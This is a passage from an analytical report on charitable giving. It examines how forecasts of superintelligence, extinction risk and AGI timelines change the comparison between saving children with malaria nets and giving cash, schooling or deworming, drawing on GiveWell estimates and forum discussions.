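The argument is therefore much weaker than it looks if superintelligence is 50 years away. It is stronger if superintelligence arrives in ten years, because nearly everyone lives to see it and the break-even returns to about 0.25. Nardo makes an exception for people with very long timelines, but on these figures a timeline of 50 years is already long enough to weaken the argument.

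### A one-off payment is not a raise for life

The model's largest error overstates the value of cash. GiveDirectly's standard programme pays each household once, but the model treats that payment as doubling the recipients' welfare for life. It also doubles their welfare in the years before the payment, since their lifetime total goes from 80 to 160. If ten 30-year-olds each gained one unit a year from now on, their individual totals would rise from 80 to 130, and the cash would be worth 4.86 instead of 6.93.

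In practice, the gains are much shorter-lived. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) estimates that Kenyan recipients spend 57% of the money in the first year, which raises their consumption by 43%. The gain falls to 13% in the second year, 10% in the third and 2% by the tenth. Over the decade, the gains add up to 96% of one year's consumption. If welfare rises in proportion to consumption, as the model implies, a recipient's lifetime total rises from 80 to about 81.

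Nardo also counts too few people. By GiveWell's figures, $5,000 reaches nearly five Kenyan households, or about 20 people including the children, who share in the spending. The table shows the value of the cash without superintelligence, which can be compared with 2.77 for saving the child.

| What the cash does | Value of the cash | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles ten people's lifetime welfare | 6.93 | 0.25 |
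| Adds one unit a year for ten people aged 30 | 4.86 | 0.15 |
| Raises 20 people's welfare by 12% for 50 years | 1.45 | None: child always ahead |
| Gives 20 people the fading gains above | 0.24 | None: child always ahead |

The 12% comes from an unpublished follow-up of a Kenyan trial, in which recipients were still spending 12% more than similar households after five to seven years. Extending that to 50 years is very optimistic. GiveWell gives the result little weight because it hasn't been peer reviewed and because the gains in a Ugandan trial of cash grants had disappeared after nine years.

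Correcting the error strengthens the case for saving the child over giving cash, but that case then no longer depends on AI. With the fading gains, saving her is worth more than 11 times as much as the cash even if superintelligence never comes.

That margin leaves room for the value of saving a child to be overestimated. GiveWell assumes that a child saved from malaria goes back to an average life expectancy. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year* considers the possibility that the same children are at risk every year, so that malaria medicine only postpones their deaths. In the worst case, a five-year programme might save 80% fewer lives than the model predicts. If the same were true of nets, $5,000 would save a fifth of a life on average, worth about 0.55, which is still more than twice the 0.24 from the cash.

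### Who starts out indifferent?

Neighbours gain from the cash too, because recipients spend much of it locally. In a Kenyan experiment by Dennis Egger and colleagues, nearby households that received no cash consumed 13% more than distant ones. The researchers estimated that each dollar produced $2.50 of economic activity. Several earlier studies had found no such benefit or a small loss, so GiveWell discounts the result heavily. It still puts the neighbours' gains in Kenya at 68% of the recipients' own, which would raise the value of the cash from 0.24 to about 0.40.

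Mainly because of this evidence, GiveWell now thinks GiveDirectly's programme does three to four times as much good as it previously estimated. The old estimate is the "cash" benchmark for GiveWell's multiples, so nets in the Nigerian example, at about 15 times cash, are still roughly four or five times as good as GiveDirectly's programme. In November 2025, GiveWell was funding programmes only if they reached eight times the benchmark, or six times for programmes that raise incomes. GiveDirectly's standard programme falls below both thresholds. *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* explains a GiveWell grant of about $4.6 million to test three versions that might reach six times the benchmark, including one in Malawi that adds grants for businesses.

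A donor who shares GiveWell's values would therefore choose nets without considering AI. GiveWell (2025) uses a finer scale of weights than the two-step one described earlier, with no sudden drop at age five. Preventing a newborn's death counts for 84 units, a five-year-old's for 134 and a 40-year-old's for 86, where one unit is still a year of doubled consumption for one person. GiveDirectly produces about 43 units for every $5,000 it spends in Kenya.

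The logarithmic model gives an even higher value to saving the child. One year of doubled welfare raises a lifetime total from 80 to 81, so saving her is worth 223 such years. Without the logarithm, saving her is worth 75. GiveWell's figure of 134 falls between the two, although it came from surveys and judgement rather than a formula like this.

A real donor could be indifferent between the two gifts, though. In early 2019, GiveWell counted a child's death as only 48 units, based on the values of its staff. A donor who still used that weight with today's evidence on cash would find the two gifts about equal, and expecting superintelligence could then decide which to choose. GiveWell raised the weight after IDinsight, a research organisation, surveyed about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports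 that a substantial share of them chose to save another life however many people would get cash instead. Some may have been refusing to put any price on life, so their answers are a poor basis for an exact weight, but they give little sign of indifference.

### Adding extinction

The basic model leaves out the possibility of catastrophe. One reader of the post objected that AI might kill everyone in most futures and greatly lengthen life in a few. AI could then reduce the median lifespan while raising the mean, and the reader wasn't sure what to make of that. Nardo was more hopeful about AI but thought the argument would hold even with "80% extinction, 10% extreme longevity and welfare, 10% business as usual".

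If AI arrives in ten years, the rescued child gains 115 years on average under those odds, compared with 75 in an ordinary life, but the median gain is only ten years. The average gain can therefore rise while the median falls.

Working out the comparison with cash requires some further assumptions:

- The good outcome and the catastrophe would come on the same date.
- The catastrophe kills everyone at once, with no decline beforehand.
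- Nobody dies of anything else before that date.
- The cash recipients are all 30, and their gains start when the money arrives.

The lifespans and welfare levels are the same as before.

| Expected benefit | AI in 50 years | AI in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the child | 3.41 | 2.38 |
| Cash as a raise for life, ten adults | 4.37 | 2.27 |
| The same, scaled to equal the child if AI never comes | 2.50 | 1.30 |
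| Cash with fading gains, 20 people | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Cash that raised recipients' incomes for life would do more good than saving the child if advanced AI were 50 years away, and about as much if it were ten years away. The claim therefore fails under the model's generous assumption about cash. It holds if the two gifts start out equally valuable, as the argument first assumes, and it holds easily under realistic assumptions about cash.

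For this pessimistic donor, saving the child is worth 2.38 if AI is ten years away, less than the 2.77 it would be worth if AI never came. Saving the child wins the scaled comparison only because the raise for life loses even more value, since most of it would have come after the catastrophe. But the gains that fade within ten years are worth more with extinction in ten years than in 50, because the same gain is a larger part of a shorter life.

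In the scaled comparison, saving the child is still better than giving cash because of the good outcome. With an 80% chance of extinction in ten years, saving her is better as long as the probability of the good outcome is above about 1.2%. If that probability were zero, giving cash would be slightly better.

Nardo goes further and suggests that nets would be better than cash even with AI one year away, a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of extreme longevity. This rests on the intuition that, for a single person, cutting the risk of dying from malaria this year from 10% to zero seems better than doubling consumption for the year. The risk is set at 10% because nets help a tenth as many people as the cash does. But the logarithmic model gives almost a tie in this case, with 0.30 for the child and 0.31 for ten adults who each have one year of doubled welfare, so anyone who shares the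 intuition is relying on something other than the model.

### If resources after AI are fixed

Another reader pointed out that the world might set aside a fixed amount of resources for human welfare after superintelligence arrives. One more survivor would then mean slightly shorter lives for everyone else, and her thousand years would be no gain overall.

Nardo answered that this is true only on an impersonal view, and that on such a view it would also not be wrong to kill 1,000 infants and replace them with equally happy people. That answer doesn't quite meet the objection, because the people who give up some of their years are also alive today, so a person-affecting donor has to count their losses.

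A better reply uses the logarithm. Suppose eight billion people share a fixed total of resources equally and the child joins them. Each person's share falls by about one part in eight billion, which lowers the logarithm of their lifetime welfare by about one eight-billionth. Across all eight billion people, the loss adds up to about 1, as it would for any other large population. The child gains 12.15, so the net benefit is about 11.15, and fixed resources remove only about a twelfth of the value of saving her.

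If welfare counts in full, the objection succeeds. Others lose exactly what she gains after superintelligence arrives, so the net gain from saving her is only the 50 years she lives before it. Cash that added a unit a year for ten people would then beat saving her at every value of p. Counting welfare in full seemed to favour the child most, with a break-even of 0.0008, but fixed resources also weaken the case for saving her most under that assumption.

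The objection also assumes that saving a child adds a person to the population. Roodman (2014) reviewed the evidence and found that this effect varies by place. In places where the average number of births per woman has been moving towards two or fewer, parents whose child survives tend to have one fewer child later.

Resources might instead grow with the population. The same reader worried that the child's share would then come from wealth people would have used in other ways, such as to create as much happiness as possible. Another possibility was that the values of everyone alive at the time would determine how humanity uses its future, and that adding one more person's values might make the decision worse. Nardo replied that a child who owed her life to altruistic donors might well care more than average about doing good. Influence might also depend on wealth, in which case the cash would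 change the result too. And a system that gave everyone alive an equal say would reward people for killing their opponents beforehand, which is a reason to expect nobody to adopt it. The arguments on both sides are very speculative, and none of them gives a donor much reason to let a child die.

Someone else asked why saving a child matters if a rich and peaceful world could create as many happy people as it liked. Nardo admitted to favouring people who already exist, because children are alive now and the longer their future could be, the more each would lose by dying. New people have no weight in the model, so a donor who doesn't share that preference needs a different comparison.

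### Cash saves lives, and nets raise incomes

Nardo lists Helen Keller Intl with GiveDirectly as a way of improving lives, but Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A supplements also save lives, at the lowest cost per life saved of GiveWell's four top charities. If the argument is right, it supports funding these supplements as well as nets.

Like cash, nets can raise incomes. In the Nigerian example, 30% of the modelled benefit came from children who avoid malaria earning more as adults. Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell’s numbers* called an earlier estimate, that nets were four times as cost-effective as cash at raising incomes, suspiciously large. The institute thought the evidence came from places quite unlike those where the charities work. If it is right, a donor who cares mainly about income has less reason to choose nets.

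More important for the AI argument, cash seems to save children's lives. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues studied one-off payments of $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in Kenya, using census data on over 100,000 births. The payments led to 48% fewer deaths before age one and 45% fewer before age five. The reduction lasted only while the money was going out, and children born in later years were no more likely to survive than others.

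GiveWell lowers the estimated 45% reduction in under-five deaths to 23%, because it had trouble explaining an effect as large as the one in the preliminary results. A 45% reduction would give these poor households an under-five death rate a third below Kenya's average. At 23%, $1 million spent in Kenya prevents about six deaths of young children, at roughly $167,000 each. In Mozambique, where more children die, the same amount prevents nearly ten.

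The $5,000 that saves one child through nets would avert about 0.03 child deaths if given as cash in Kenya. Those averted deaths are a small part of GiveDirectly's value today, but they would be nearly all of it if superintelligence were certain (p = 1). If each child saved would gain the same 12.15 as the Zambian child, the averted deaths are worth about 0.36, while the extra income is worth 0.00053 even if it lasts for life. Counting the averted deaths therefore reduces the child's advantage at p = 1 from a factor of 23,000 to about 33, because saving a life through cash costs about 33 times as much as through nets.

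Better targeting could narrow the gap further. *Study giving cash to mothers cut infant deaths in half*, an online discussion of the Kenyan trial, quotes the researchers' estimate that giving the cash only to women in the last three months of pregnancy would avert a child's death for about $39,000. GiveDirectly has announced a pilot in Kenya to test cash for pregnant women, though it expects its programmes always to cost more per life saved than those of leading health charities. At $39,000 per life, cash would save about one-eighth as many lives as the same money spent on nets.

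## Two arguments that AI makes a life saved today worth less

So far in this report, the possibility of advanced AI has mostly made saving a child look more valuable, because she might live for centuries. Two common arguments say it makes saving her less valuable. The first is that everyone may die soon, so a rescue gains only a few years. The second is that a good AI would have saved the child anyway, so the donation is redundant. The formula for V already includes the risk of early death. It leaves out redundancy, which matters little for bed nets but does weaken the case for some other charities.

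### If everyone saved dies within ten years

In *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mikhail Samin asked whether anyone had compared charities assuming the world would end in 5 to 15 years. He guessed that the ranking of the best charities might change a lot. His follow-up post, *Saving lives near the precipice*, explains why someone worried about extinction would ask this. He believed that promising projects to reduce the risk already had all the money they could use, so donors had to decide what to do with the rest of their money. One reader doubted this because money might become more useful later, for example to lobby for regulation.

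In a quick estimate from another forum discussion, saving a life normally gains 40 years but would gain only five if extinction were five years away, so the same money would buy an eighth as much life. A charity that saves a life for £5,000 would have to do it for £625 to be as cost-effective as before.

That estimate treats extinction as certain. If a catastrophe comes in T years with probability p_D, and the child would otherwise have lived 60 more, she loses p_D × (60 − T) years on average. With T at ten and no life extension in any future, the $5,000 donation does as follows:

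| Chance of extinction in ten years | Expected years gained | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | $83 |
| 20% | 50 | $100 |
| 50% | 35 | $143 |
| 100% | 10 | $500 |

A donor who puts the risk at 20% should therefore value saving a life a sixth less. This reduction is smaller than the usual uncertainty about how many children die of malaria.

Someone who answered Samin's question suggested treating the risk as a discount rate. A 20% chance of doom within 20 years is about 1.1% a year, and GiveWell could add a box for it to its spreadsheets. The same person noted that the risk probably changes from year to year, which makes a difference over a whole life. Applying 1.1% to all 60 years leaves the child with about 44 expected years and implies a 49% chance of doom by the end. If the danger passes after the first 20 years, she can expect about 50. A donor who thinks AI will either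 kill everyone fairly soon or not at all should therefore stop applying the discount at some point.

Samin replied that a discount would give a better estimate of the years gained but wouldn't help anyone choose between charities. He argued that donors should keep saving lives even if saving one turned out to cost $15,000, because a life is worth far more than that. He imagined that our descendants might one day take apart stars to save one person. Donors can't save everybody now, so they need to know which charity does the most with each dollar, and a discount that reduced every charity's results equally wouldn't change the ranking.

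But a discount rate doesn't reduce every charity's results equally. At 1.1% a year, a benefit spread over 60 years loses about 27% of its value, while one that arrives this year loses almost nothing. Samin wanted a tool that would rank charities using a donor's probability of extinction in each year, which amounts to applying a discount rate that changes over time. He also accepted that the discounts might be similar for all the charities, in which case there would be little point in going further.

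### Which rankings move

GiveWell's weights allow a rough version of the comparison Samin asked for. GiveWell values a year of full health at 2.3 units, which it calculated by dividing the value of preventing a death by the number of years the person had left, then averaging the results for ages ten and up. If everyone dies in ten years, saving someone who would survive until then is therefore worth about 23 units.

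| What the donation does | GiveWell's value | Value if everyone dies in ten years | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves a newborn | 84 | 23 | 27% |
| Saves a child aged one to four | 127 | 23 | 18% |
| Saves a five-year-old | 134 | 23 | 17% |
| Saves a 40-year-old | 86 | 23 | 27% |
| Saves someone over 80 | 12 | about 12 | nearly all |
| Prevents a lifetime with clubfoot | 30 | 5.5 | 18% |
| Doubles one person's consumption this year | 1 | 1 | all |

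Charities that save young children all become less cost-effective by similar amounts. GiveWell's four top charities mostly save young children, so their order by cost per life saved doesn't change, and a year of life would cost between $350 and $550 at each. Samin expected the same for two malaria charities that were equally cost-effective and helped the same people in the same region. Treating clubfoot, a deformity present at birth, also stays as valuable relative to saving a child as it was before, because its benefits last a lifetime too. Saving a 40-year-old, however, goes from being about two-thirds as valuable as saving a five-year-old to being equally valuable.

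The comparison between nets and cash changes most. In the Nigerian example, nets were about 15 times as good as GiveWell's old cash benchmark. If only ten years are left, preventing a child's death loses about four-fifths of its value, and preventing a death at an older age loses about two-thirds. The benefit from higher adult incomes disappears, because a child under five would never reach working age. If the remaining adjustments stay in proportion, that multiple of 15 falls to about 2.4.

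Cash keeps most of its value because the income gains fade within a decade anyway. After its re-evaluation, GiveWell put GiveDirectly's programme at 2.6 to 3.8 times the old benchmark, depending on the country. Some of that value comes from preventing child deaths and would shrink as it does for nets, so the multiple would fall to perhaps 2 to 3.5. Nets, which had been four or five times better than cash, would then be about as good.

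Samin was right that the ranking of nets and cash could change, but that takes an extreme forecast. If extinction within ten years is less than certain, nets still do their usual good in the futures where it doesn't happen. With cash at about three times the benchmark, a donor would have to be roughly 95% sure of extinction for cash to match nets, and any chance of a very long life for the child would push that figure higher. In Nardo's logarithmic model, nets do more good than cash even if extinction is certain. Ten more years triple the lifetime welfare of a child who has lived only five, a logarithmic gain of 1.10, while the fading gains from cash are worth about 0.47.

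One reader of Samin's post disliked using extinction risk to evaluate help for people now alive, but couldn't say exactly why. A possible reason is that a child with malaria seems to have the same claim to be saved however long the world will last. Someone who takes this view counts deaths prevented and ignores years gained, as in a simple cost per life saved, so extinction in ten years wouldn't change the value of saving the child. Few people would hold this view without limit, though, because it implies that saving someone for an afternoon is as good as saving them for 60 years.

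### If AI would have saved the child anyway

A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania put both arguments into one calculator, described in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026). To compare a career in AI safety with earning money to donate, the student had to estimate what a donation to GiveWell's charities was worth if AGI might come soon. In the calculator, $4,000 saves a two-year-old who can then expect to live 58 more years.

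| Future | Probability | Share of value kept | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives and goes well | 28.5% | 10% | 2.9% |
| AI catastrophe | 0.2% | 3.1% | less than 0.01% |
| No AGI yet | 71.3% | 100% | 71.3% |
| **Total** | | | **74%** |

Dividing $4,000 by 0.74 gives an effective cost of about $5,400 per life. In the catastrophe, the child dies about two years after her rescue, so she gets only a small part of the 58 years she would otherwise have had. In the good outcome, AI solves poverty and malaria within a few years. The student reasons that the child would then have survived without the donation, but still counts 10% of the donation's value, which the student admits is a guess, to allow for a delay before AI's benefits reach her.

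Almost all of the discount comes from the good outcome. It removes 25.7 percentage points of the donation's value, and the catastrophe removes 0.2.

Two of the inputs were wrong. In May 2026, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the group had never given the 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe that the student attributed to it. In Samotsvety (2022), the average of 11 forecasts was a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, with individual answers from 3% to 91.5%. The student had also cited a January 2026 timeline that didn't exist. The actual timeline, Samotsvety (2023), gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Its forecasters' average date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2041, while the calculator has AGI arriving around 2033. The student added a correction, left the rest of the post unchanged, and now endorses it only as an illustration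 of what sceptical assumptions imply.

Correcting the risk of catastrophe has a surprisingly small effect. The calculator's 0.2% risk is about 0.75% of the 28.7% chance that AGI arrives in the period. Raising that share to 25% makes catastrophe 7.2% likely and the good outcome 21.5% likely. The donation then keeps 73.7% of its value, compared with 74.2% before, although catastrophe is more than 30 times as likely. The change is small because, in the calculator, a good outcome reduces the donation's value nearly as much as the death of everyone does. Saving a child counts for 10% of an ordinary rescue if the child lives to enjoy a world without poverty or malaria, and for 3.1% if AI kills the child at four.

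The last row of the table, "No AGI yet", causes a different problem. It includes futures in which AGI arrives later, perhaps while the child is still young, but the calculator gives them full value. Suppose the calculation ran to 2100, using Samotsvety's 81% for transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) and 25% for catastrophe. That leaves 56% for the good outcome and 19% for no transformative AI. If the donation still kept 10% of its value in the good outcome, and catastrophe came after 15 years, it would keep only about 31% of its value overall, and saving a life would cost nearly $13,000. Much of that increase would come from AI arriving decades after malaria would have killed the child.

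### Why the rescue is not redundant

Suppose malaria would kill the child in 2027 and AI ends malaria in 2033. Without the net, she dies six years before AI could help her, but with it she lives to benefit from everything AI brings. The donation makes the whole difference between those outcomes, so none of it is redundant. The student mistakenly treated the end of malaria in 2033 as if it would also prevent her death in 2027.

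The good outcome should therefore keep at least 100% of the donation's value, unless the new medicine somehow shortens her life. If it lengthens her life, it should keep more. With the earlier placeholder of 1,000 years, the good outcome is worth 1,000/58, or about 17 times an ordinary rescue. The student's other inputs then give:

0.285 × 17.24 + 0.002 × 0.031 + 0.713 × 1 = 5.6

So the donation is worth about 5.6 times its face value, and the effective cost of saving a life is about $710. The table repeats the calculation for shorter lives and for the corrected risk.

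| What the good outcome gives the child | Cost per life, student's inputs | Cost per life, 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as AI would have saved her (10% kept) | $5,400 | $5,400 |
| An ordinary 58 years | $4,000 | $4,300 |
| Life to 150 | $2,800 | $3,200 |
| 1,000 more years | $710 | $900 |

In the second row, AI ends malaria but does not lengthen lifespans, and the student's 26% discount almost disappears. The higher risk of catastrophe now raises the cost of a life, as it should, because the calculation counts a good future for the child as a benefit, and a catastrophe would take that away. The $710 and $900 figures are as doubtful as the thousand years they depend on, and they apply only if everyone saved gets the treatment. If each person had a 50% chance of getting it, the $710 would rise to about $1,200.

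One version of the argument has some force. Nets take time to buy and deliver, so AI might end malaria after a donation is made but before the death the donation would have prevented. In a discussion of GiveWell's discount rate, Michael St Jules called this unlikely, because GiveWell had been recommending donations that would help people within a couple of years. If transformative AI has a 4% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives within three years is about 11%. That figure overstates the chance that AI would make the nets unnecessary, because AI would also have to stop malaria in rural Zambia immediately, and even Amodei expects its benefits to take years to reach the poorest countries.

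The delay can be longer for money given now. Lewars points out that a donated dollar may already be in use, committed to a later delivery, or still waiting to be granted. The nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo will arrive over three years, so the last of them should still be protecting people around 2030. A donor who expects AI to end malaria by then has a reason to prefer programmes that spend quickly, while one who expects it in the late 2030s can ignore how quickly a programme spends.

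Samin drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the redundancy argument. In a reply under his post, he suggested that if humanity aligns superintelligence, donors might do the most good by delaying deaths until it arrives. Even a short delay could then be valuable. For example, a treatment might give a dying patient five more years, with a 10% chance that aligned AI arrives in that time and gives her another thousand. She would gain about 105 years on average, compared with five if AI is ignored. Malaria medicine that only postpones a child's death would also do more good than it seems to if the child lives until aligned AI arrives.

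### Where AI does make a donation redundant

The redundancy argument works when the harm would come after AI could have prevented it. For example, a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) protects a girl from cervical cancer that would usually develop decades later. Suppose she would otherwise die of it at 50, and AI arrives in 15 years, with the same probabilities for each outcome as before. AI very likely cures the cancer in the good outcome, and in a catastrophe she dies long before it develops. The vaccine saves her only if there is no transformation, or if she is one of the few people AI's medicine never reaches, so it keeps just over half of its usual value. With the same inputs, saving a five-year-old from malaria this year keeps 82% of its usual value, even if nobody's life gets longer.

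The relevant date is when the treatment reaches the patient, which could be long after its invention. If AI finds a cure in 2035 but the cure takes 20 years to reach rural clinics, preventing a death there in 2045 still has its full value. A charity's work is therefore less likely to become redundant in places where new medicine arrives late than in Boston.

Slow research is more exposed. A malaria vaccine programme that needs 20 years has little value if AI designs a better vaccine in ten, and none if AI kills everyone first. Efforts to eradicate a disease are similarly exposed, because much of their benefit comes from preventing cases after the disease is gone. But these efforts can also prevent many deaths before they finish. Only the benefits that would come after AI arrives are at risk, and a partly finished programme might help AI finish the job faster. Tristan Cook's *Neartermists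 should consider AGI timelines in their spending* builds a spending model around this difference between slow and fast programmes.

People who deliver nets have less reason to change their plans. Someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation wrote in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* that AGI timelines "don't matter" to the daily work of making net distributions more efficient. The foundation follows progress on vaccines, new insecticides and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild mosquito population. Any of these could reduce the need for nets before AGI does.

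Higher income later in life also loses value, as the cash did in Nardo's model. OscarD (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, argued that GiveWell's discount rate allows too little for this. The rate was 4% a year, made up of 1.7 points for rising incomes, 0.9 for benefits that build on one another, such as lower stress, and 1.4 for the chance that some upheaval would stop the benefits from arriving. GiveWell's spreadsheet, *Moral weights and discount rate*, includes nothing for impatience, so GiveWell did not discount benefits just for coming later.

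OscarD compared the 1.4% with two forecasts of transformative AI made in 2022. One gave even odds by 2040, which implies a chance of about 3.8% a year, and the other gave even odds by 2059, which implies about 1.9%. He then tried overall discount rates of 7% and 5% to allow for AI and other upheavals. Deworming programmes, which GiveWell values mainly because treated children may earn more as adults, lost 45% to 46% of their value at the 7% rate and 19% at the 5% rate.

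It would be a mistake to use the same rate for lives saved. Applying a rate of 3.8% would reduce a child's 60 years to about 23 years, as though the years she lived after AI arrived had no value. St Jules made this objection in reply to OscarD. He thought that only the chance of extinction or global catastrophe should reduce the value of saving a life, and that a good outcome might increase it. He also agreed that extra income would probably be worth less to people who benefit from AI. OscarD called these good points and suggested that the life expectancy of someone alive now might be over 100 years, perhaps far more.

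Nets both save lives and raise adult incomes. In the Nigerian example, higher adult incomes made up 30% of the modelled value, and most of those gains would come after AI arrives in the 15-year scenario. If the gains count for nothing in either the good outcome or a catastrophe, which together have a probability of 0.5, nets lose about 15% of their value. A good outcome that added only a few decades to the lives nets save would make up for that loss.

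Donations planned for much later are the most likely to be redundant. In *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines*, a biologist working on lung disease explained why fast progress in AI was a reason to give to global health soon. If superintelligence goes badly, there will be nobody to help in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need the help much. Both possibilities reduce the value of a donation in 2040 without reducing the value of saving a child this year.

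A reply to the biologist questioned whether the outcomes are so clear-cut. AI could replace most human labour and leave billions of people with no savings, while those who already owned capital became much richer. Someone who had saved could then give more to people who badly needed it. This case, in which AI neither kills people nor makes them prosperous, doesn't fit well into any of the report's three futures. It weakens the reason to give everything now, but it doesn't make the child's rescue redundant, since here too she would need to be alive to receive the help.

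### Could AI bring back the dead?

The objections to redundancy so far all assume that death is permanent. If AI could restore a child who died in 2027, she would lose only the years between her death and her restoration. She might still have her thousand years, and the donation to save her would have achieved much less.

Cryonics organisations have stored people at very low temperatures since 1967, hoping that future medicine will revive them. Nobody has yet revived a person or any other mammal stored this way. In 2018, the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that the connections between its cells were visible under an electron microscope. The chemicals that fix those connections in place also kill the cells, so bringing the animal back would require reading its memories from the structure and rebuilding them in something else. Nobody knows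 whether the structure holds enough information for that.

None of this would help the Zambian child. Her family would bury her, and within days the connections in her brain would decay beyond any known means of recovery. An AI would have to reconstruct her from other evidence, such as photographs and her parents' memories, and a five-year-old from a poor village leaves very little. An adult with decades of letters and recordings would leave more, but still far less than a record of their mind.

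Discussions of life-saving charity hardly mention the possibility. In the closest example, a commenter on Samin's post considered what to do if an asteroid were certain to end humanity, and proposed leaving remains, perhaps on the Moon, which might help aliens "to resurrect human beings".

The probability would have to be very high to matter. In the first worked example, V was 303 years. Let r be the chance that, in the good outcome, AI would restore the child if she died now. Saving her would then gain her the 15 years before AI arrives in any case, but the 985 years after that only with probability 1 − r:

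V = 0.27 × (15 + 985 × (1 − r)) + 33

A 1% chance of restoration lowers V from 303 to about 300, and a 10% chance lowers it to 276. V falls below 60 only if r is above 91%, which means a donor would have to be almost sure that aligned AI could and would restore a buried child.

Even a perfect physical copy might not count as the same person. Some philosophers think a person survives if something with her memories and character exists later, while others require the same living brain or body. On the second view, no reconstruction could give the dead child her life back. The first view allows it in principle, but only if her memories could be restored, and they would be gone. If her DNA survived, AI could use it to make something like an identical twin, with none of her memories.

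## Quick relief or benefits spread over decades

Pain medicine for a dying patient does all its good within days, while an extra year of schooling does most of its good over the following decades, mainly by raising the pupil's earnings. A donor who expects AGI soon has some reason to prefer the pain medicine, because the extra earnings may stop mattering once AGI arrives. In 2022, Tristan Cook modelled how a charitable funder should respond, dividing programmes into "fast" ones, which help only in the year someone pays for them, and "slow" ones, which go on helping for years.

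Cook's fast examples include pain relief and paying people to eat fewer animal products, if they return to their old diet when the payments stop. His slow examples include better education and animal welfare laws. He thought most of the best-value programmes in global health and animal welfare were slow. But if only benefits in the first year counted, some fast programmes would probably do better. Cook thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same programmes were best whether or not later benefits counted.

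### A small example

Suppose two programmes cost the same. The fast one produces 60 units of benefit at once. The slow one produces 10 units now and 10 more each year after that, in 30 instalments. Cook assumes that slow programmes stop mattering when AGI arrives, so an instalment due in t years counts only if AGI hasn't arrived by then. If the chance of AGI is a in every year, the slow programme is worth on average:

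10 × [1 − (1 − a)^30] / a

| Yearly chance of AGI | Even odds of AGI within | Slow programme | Slow, with a 4% discount rate as well | Fast programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 300 | 180 | 60 |
| 3% | 23 years | 200 | 130 | 60 |
| 10% | 7 years | 96 | 73 | 60 |

The slow programme is still better at 10%, but only 1.6 times as good as the fast one, down from five times. Without the discount rate, the fast programme is better only if the yearly chance of AGI is above about 17%, which means even odds of AGI within four years.

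Metaculus's forecast of October 2032 for the first fully general AI implies an annual chance of arrival of about 11%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey implies about 2%. A slow programme that starts with five times the benefit of quick relief still does more good under either forecast. If it starts with only twice the benefit, 120 units over 30 years against 60, its expected benefit falls to 80 units at an annual chance of 3% and to 38 at 10%.

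### A whole budget over time

Cook's model covers a fund that can spend its money or save it. The first equation tracks the fund itself:

dM/dt = r·M − x_F − x_S

M is the money left and r is the interest it earns after inflation. The fund spends x_F a year on fast programmes and x_S on slow ones. The second equation tracks B, the benefit that slow programmes already under way are producing:

dB/dt = c_S·x_S^α_S − λ·B

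New spending adds to B. The constant c_S sets how effective that spending is, and α_S sets how quickly returns diminish as the fund spends more. The benefits of past spending fade at a rate of λ a year.

The funder chooses x_F and x_S over time to make the total good done, U, as large as possible:

U = ∫ e^(−kt) × { [(c_F·x_F)^α_F + B] × P(no AGI by t) + w × M^α_F × P(AGI arrives at t) } dt

Here c_F and α_F are the corresponding parameters for fast programmes. The first part of the expression adds up fast and slow benefits for as long as there is no AGI. The second part covers the possibility, with probability w, that the funder learns a year ahead that AGI is coming and spends everything left on fast programmes. The discount rate k accounts for other catastrophes and the chance that good opportunities run out.

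In Cook's first example, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. The best fast programmes do five times as much good as slow ones in the first year but a quarter as much over the long run, before any allowance for AGI or discounting. The fund earns 5% a year, k is 3% and w is 50%. The best plan is to fund both kinds of programme, partly because the fund soon uses up the cheapest slow opportunities. In the second example, the two dates are 2030 and 2040 and everything else is the same, and the best plan is to spend more on fast programmes than in the first.

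A rough calculation shows how close the two programmes are. If the slow programme does 1 unit of good in its first year and 20 in the long run, while the fast one does 5, then the slow programme's benefits fade by about 5% a year. With the 3% discount rate and AGI arriving at a constant yearly rate a, the slow programme's total becomes 1/(0.05 + 0.03 + a).

| Even odds of AGI in | Slow programme | Fast programme |
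|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.5 | 5 |
| 18 years (2040, seen from 2022) | 8.4 | 5 |
| 8 years (2030, seen from 2022) | 6.0 | 5 |
| 4 years (2030, seen from 2026) | 3.9 | 5 |

When Cook wrote, the first dollar was better spent on the slow programme under either forecast. The order switches when the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving is about six years away, so someone who still gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 should now fund the fast programme first.

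Cook warned that his model wasn't very robust, that its results were sensitive to the inputs, and that he had made it for illustration, not for decisions. It assumes that opportunities to do good never change, and he called his treatment of the discount rate slapdash. He only weakly endorsed his practical conclusions, which were that funders should discount slow programmes to account for AGI, spend somewhat faster, and perhaps prepare to spend a great deal at short notice.

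### Deworming, schooling, cash and nets

The next table shows how much of its value each programme keeps if benefits after AGI don't count. The schedule of benefits for cash roughly follows GiveWell's estimate of how the gains fade, and the other schedules are simple assumptions.

| Programme | When the benefits come | Kept at 3% a year | Kept at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | At once | 100% | 100% |
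| Cash | Mostly within three years | 95% | 84% |
| Schooling | For 40 years, starting in five | 50% | 15% |
| Deworming | For 40 years, starting in ten | 43% | 9% |
| Nets, as 60 more years for a child | For 60 years, starting now | 47% | 17% |

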